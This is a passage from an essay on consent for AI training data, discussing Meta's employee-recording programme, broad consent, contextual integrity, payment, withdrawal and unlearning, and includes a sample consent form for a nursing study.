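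Meta had a good reason to want the data, because its models still struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and the web contains plenty of finished spreadsheets but few records of the clicks that produced them. According to the technology news site DIGIT, Mark Zuckerberg told a staff meeting in May that AI models were learning from "watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire. He also said that no humans were reviewing the recordings. The comparison with contractors explains why Meta preferred to record its own employees, but not why it couldn't ask employees to volunteer.

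Later that month the Reuters reporters Paul and Sterling revealed that the software covered more than 200 apps and websites. Meta had acknowledged in a document for employees that it would also capture emails and messages that colleagues abroad sent to people in the United States. One employee concluded from the log files that the software also recorded code changes, web addresses and copied text. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about them.

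As a concession, the company said in June that employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for a full exemption. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes* notes that Meta did not explain who would qualify for an exemption. Later that month, Meta suspended the programme because anyone in the company could have opened the collected data. Engadget's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026) reports that the data included private conversations and performance data. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed it.

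The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme resumed. It had collected the recordings to train models but had not said whether it had done so, and there is no public evidence that it did.

*Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers* (Mion, 2026) reports that twenty-six employees sued Meta in July, alleging that it had used AI and keystroke monitoring to single out people on medical or parental leave for layoffs. Law360's *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts* reports that the judge did not intend to block most of the layoffs immediately. Nothing public connects the alleged monitoring with the training programme, and Zuckerberg had told staff that Meta was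 not using the recordings for "surveillance or performance tracking".

Employers don't need consent for everything. Meta can tell its staff which software to use, and it owns the code they write. It could argue that a record of how they write the code is also a product of their paid work. But the recordings included private messages, and they might help to replace the staff who were recorded, a use few of them had in mind when they signed their contracts. Meta could defend the programme as a condition of employment, but it couldn't claim that its staff had consented to it.

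European regulators have long doubted that employees can freely consent to monitoring by their employer, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. Even if Meta made its programme optional, it would need to address that fear. It could reduce it by having an outside firm keep the list of volunteers, so that no manager would know who was on it.

### Agreeing to uses nobody can describe yet

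Broad consent is agreement to a range of future uses that nobody can list in advance. Medical researchers have long relied on it for stored blood and tissue. The revised Common Rule allows a version of it for later research on identifiable information. Researchers must describe the general types of research, the information involved, whether they might share it and how long they may keep it. The preamble to the GDPR similarly accepts consent to "certain areas of scientific research", though neither provision was written with commercial AI products in mind.

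*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) doubts that consent to training can be specific or informed at all, because not even the developers can predict how a writer's style will show up in the output of a model trained on their work. The same reasoning would rule out consent to giving a blood sample for research, since nobody can predict what researchers will find in it, yet most people think a donor can agree to give one. A writer can understand "we will train commercial writing tools on your stories" without foreseeing every sentence a model might produce. The argument is much stronger against vague phrases like "to improve our services".

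Consent is harder to judge for older research data. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) discusses AI models that learn from brain recordings, often pooled from decades of earlier studies. Some participants agreed to narrow terms, and others to any "future research on health and disease". Because broad consent covers only the people who gave it, a developer who pools the recordings has to follow the strictest terms or leave some studies out.

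Broad consent is easier to defend if someone other than the company can say no to a later use. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes assemblies in which affected people question a company and decide together. In one of its scenarios, a data protection authority convenes an assembly because platforms want to sell users' pictures to an AI start-up. An assembly could represent people who appear in other users' photos and have no setting to control how those photos are used. But a majority can't consent for somebody who would have refused, so individuals would still need a right to opt out.

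### The expectations people had when they shared

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, not simply on secrecy or control. She calls this theory contextual integrity. Describing a flow requires specifying the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the terms on which it is passed on. Changing any of these may break a norm, even if nothing secret gets out.

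Suppose a Meta employee in Dublin tells a colleague in California that she has a migraine and will miss a meeting. She expects him to tell the team, not to pass her message to an AI training team. In a similar legal argument, Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, told Paul and Sterling that training on a work chat is incompatible with its original purpose of communicating at work. Meta told the Irish regulator that European employees' data was not part of the tool's "primary purpose". By Nissenbaum's standard, the tool's purpose hardly matters, since the message reaches the training team whether or not Meta was looking for it.

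The theory also explains why people can object to training on something they published. Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, quote an essayist who had published throughout their gender transitions. The essayist was happy for people to find the old pieces online, where readers could see when they were written. A language model would lose that context, and the essayist feared people might use its output against their community.

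Breaking a norm about how information is shared can sometimes be justified. Nissenbaum treats the breach as a warning, then asks who gains and loses and whether the new flow of information serves the purpose of the setting. A hospital that searches old records for dangerous drug combinations may surprise its patients, but the search serves the purpose of medicine. By the same reasoning, using medical chats to correct a chatbot's wrong answers is easier to justify than using them to sell advertisements.

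The main difficulty is that chatbots are too new to have settled norms. One user treats ChatGPT as a search engine and another as a therapist. Companies can also change what people expect by announcing a practice often enough. Expectations have to include some idea of what is fair in the setting. If they were only predictions of what companies will do, nobody could object to a practice once it became common.

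Indian law leaves less room for such arguments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that India's data protection act has a fixed list of uses that need no consent and no equivalent of legitimate interest. A company that wants to train on old customer data beyond the original consent must ask for consent again, anonymise the data or not use it. The list includes employment-related purposes, so an employer might argue that it covers a programme like Meta's.

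### What counts as a fair return

Many of the professional writers who spoke to Gero and colleagues wanted payment, but several saw that their share might be tiny. A book of 100,000 words takes up about 0.6 megabytes. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly 700 gigabytes of text, so one book would be a little less than a millionth of it. Gero and colleagues give a much smaller share, which doesn't match their own figures. If a company divided $1 billion among all its sources by length, the book's author would get about $860. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, so the author would get about $9 if Meta divided the same amount that way.

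A text's length is a poor measure of its value as training data. Gero and colleagues cite experiments in which books were among the most useful training data, and a developer would surely pay more for a novel than for spam of the same length. One journalist in the study said, "I don't actually want a check for 23 cents". Others suggested something like stock options, or grants and taxes to offset the disruption to writers' work. Grants would suit writers who worry more about their profession than about their own books.

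The usual argument for chatbots is that users receive a valuable service in return for their data. This is a reasonable exchange for a free service if users know about it. But consumers who pay for a subscription often get the same default setting, so they give up their data as well as their money. A fairer offer would let people pay a little more, or accept lower usage limits, to keep their chats out of training.

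The return may also go to the wrong person. If Claire's chatbot writes her a good letter about the damp, she benefits, but the health details she shared are her son's. Roytburg mentions a report that OpenAI asked contractors to upload real documents from their previous jobs after removing confidential material. The contractor gets paid, but former colleagues who helped write a presentation get nothing and may never know it was uploaded.

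Zuckerberg's remark about contractors suggests that the recordings of Meta's employees had a value beyond their ordinary work, although some would say their salaries were payment enough. But a bonus would not have made the programme voluntary, and the Belmont Report warned that excessive pay can even weaken consent.

### Withdrawing after training

Someone who withdraws may want the company to stop collecting data, delete its stored copy, leave the data out of the next model or remove its effects from existing models. The first three require only good records, but de-identification can make even these difficult. Paul and Sterling report that Meta had "dissociated" the recordings from employees' identities and so could not find or delete a particular person's data. This protected employees from anyone reading the files, but it also prevented them from withdrawing.

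Withdrawal of consent is harder to honor once a model has been trained on the data. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) calls deletion generally infeasible at that stage, and withdrawal pointless. "Pointless" is too strong, because a company can still leave the data out of later models, as Meta said it would in the Cologne case, although this doesn't change a model already in use.

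How much that matters depends partly on what the model has memorised. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginning of a passage from their training data and checked whether the models continued it word for word. Larger models memorised more, and all were more likely to memorise passages repeated many times in the data. GPT-J, a fairly small model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to reproduce about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel.

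Copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the web, while Claire's letter would probably appear in the training data once, so her risk is much lower.

Researchers have tried to remove data from models without fully retraining them, an approach called machine unlearning. *MUSE* (Shi et al., 2024) tested eight methods on books and news articles. Most reduced the model's ability to recite the text, but all except one left strong signs of the text they were meant to remove, and the models also became less useful. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Compressing the models by rounding their internal numbers, a routine way to make them cheaper to run, raised that figure to 83%, because unlearning had changed the numbers so little that rounding often reversed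 the change.

A developer can instead limit each item's influence from the start, using a method called differential privacy. Let D be the training data with a particular item included and D′ the same data without it. Training is differentially private if, for any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

The smaller ε is, the less difference the item can make, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained this way with an ε of 2, which means that including one item could make a given result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the allowance. Each item was a passage of 1,024 tokens, so someone who wrote hundreds of passages would get much weaker protection. VaultGemma performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. For now,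 most developers can't honestly promise that withdrawal will undo training.

### The case for training without asking

Someone could accept all this and still think companies should train on people's data without asking. The risk to most people is very small, because a model will probably never repeat a detail from a single chat. The benefits may be large, since better models can help people who can't afford a lawyer or live far from a doctor. The philosopher John Harris argued in 2005 that people who benefit from medical research have a duty to support it. Chatbot users similarly benefit from what developers learned from earlier users.

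Relying on volunteers can also produce misleading data. Tu and colleagues (2004) studied a Canadian stroke registry that required patients' consent. Of the patients who enrolled, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not enroll. Doctors who relied on the registry alone would have greatly underestimated how deadly stroke is.

The same could happen with chats. Suppose that 1% of conversations involve a personal crisis, and that one in ten users would share an ordinary conversation but only one in a hundred would share a crisis. Crises would then make up about 0.1% of the volunteered data. The developer could count each one ten times, but that would not help if the people in the worst trouble had shared nothing.

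The argument from small risks is weaker for a whole service than for one user. If each of 900 million users had a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful leak, about 900 people would be harmed. The argument also addresses only privacy, which is just one reason for refusing. Anonymity would not have reassured a mathematician who didn't want to help OpenAI build stronger models. Harris's duty is more convincing for research that everyone can use than for a product that one company owns and sells.

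The problem with volunteers is more serious, and polite requests will not solve it. But it justifies a narrower practice than training on everybody's chats by default. A developer could look for dangerous answers in a limited sample of crisis conversations, under strict access rules, and then pay clinicians and people who have been through similar crises to write better training examples. This would cost more and might miss some faults, but it would still let developers study the most important conversations without training on all of them.

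### What people say they want

In the 2025 study, Gero and colleagues interviewed 33 writers in the United States and Canada, including novelists, poets, journalists and fan fiction writers, for about an hour each. Many disliked what large companies were doing, but not all rejected training. Some liked the idea of influencing future models, and some whose racial groups were under-represented in literature wanted their work included. One poet said they would be more interested in taking part if they knew the "end result". Several would have gladly contributed to a tool for teaching people to read, but saw no way to stop companies from using the same model for other purposes.

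The researchers chose writers to get a range of opinions, so the study can't show how common each view is. The questions about consent were also mostly hypothetical. Gero and colleagues report that the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, surveyed 2,400 of its members in late 2023 and found nearly universal opposition to training without permission. The two results are compatible, because someone who objects to a company taking a book without asking might still say yes if asked.

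People who accept terms may not agree with them. The University of Southampton's *Users engage with online health platforms despite privacy concerns* (2026) describes interviews with 22 British adults, eight of whom had experienced a mental health condition. Twelve said they generally did not trust the internet, but they kept using it and put up with cookie settings that made them uncomfortable. The researchers call this "digital resignation". One participant said, "If you don't accept, you can't use the majority of online services."

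The sample was small, the interviews took place in 2023, and the participants discussed health websites and cookies rather than AI training. The study therefore can't show what chatbot users think about training, but it does give a reason not to count millions of unchanged default settings as consent.

At Meta, more than 1,800 employees signed a petition to end the recording. The layoff figures imply a workforce of roughly 80,000, so only about 2% signed, but the software was installed only in the United States, and signing may have felt risky while the company was cutting jobs. One employee told the BBC that many colleagues supported better AI but objected to how Meta had introduced the programme (GMX, 2026). This account is second-hand, but it fits what the writers said. Many people seem to care about who asks and on what terms, as well as whether training happens.

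### Writing the terms of a study or product

Suppose a company pays a British university to study how 200 nurses use an AI tool for drafting patient notes, and also wants to train its models on the drafts. The nurses should choose separately whether to join the study and whether to allow training on their drafts, with neither box ticked in advance. Before they start, they could read something like this:

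| Subject | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | Northfield AI is paying for this study and sells the drafting tool. |
| Purposes | The university will measure how long each note takes and how many errors it contains. |
| Training | If you tick the second box, Northfield may also train its note-writing models on your drafts and corrections. It must ask you again before any other use. |
| Access | Three university researchers will read your drafts. Northfield will receive them only if you tick the second box, and its staff may then read them. |
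| Pay | You will receive £150 for the study, and £30 more if you allow training. |
| Deletion | You can withdraw your drafts until 30 June, before training starts. After that, we will delete our copies and leave them out of new models, but existing models will keep what they have learned. |
| Review | The university's ethics board has approved this study and must approve any changes. You can complain to the board directly. |

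The payment for training is kept small so that nobody feels they can't afford to refuse, and the nurses' hospital should not learn who refused. The nurses should write about invented patients, because they can't consent on behalf of real ones.

These promises also need to be in the contract between Northfield and the university, unlike OpenAI's verbal promise about FrontierMath. A university should refuse a confidentiality clause like Epoch AI's, which would hide the sponsor's name from participants. It should also keep the list linking nurses to their drafts separate from the drafts until the withdrawal date, and Northfield should record which drafts it used to train each model. The study by Gero and colleagues followed some of this practice. An ethics board approved the study, and the team removed or changed identifying details and deleted the recordings within a year of finishing.

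A company can't send every change to a consumer chatbot to a university ethics board, but it can use much the same consent wording as university research. It could ask for consent before a user's first message, as WildChat did, and again at the end of any conversation it particularly wants to use. An outside auditor could check each year whether the training data includes chats from people who refused. If the company later wants to use old chats for a new purpose, it should ask the users first and treat silence as a refusal.

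If the company planned to release its model for anyone to download, it would also have to warn people that it could not recall downloaded copies.
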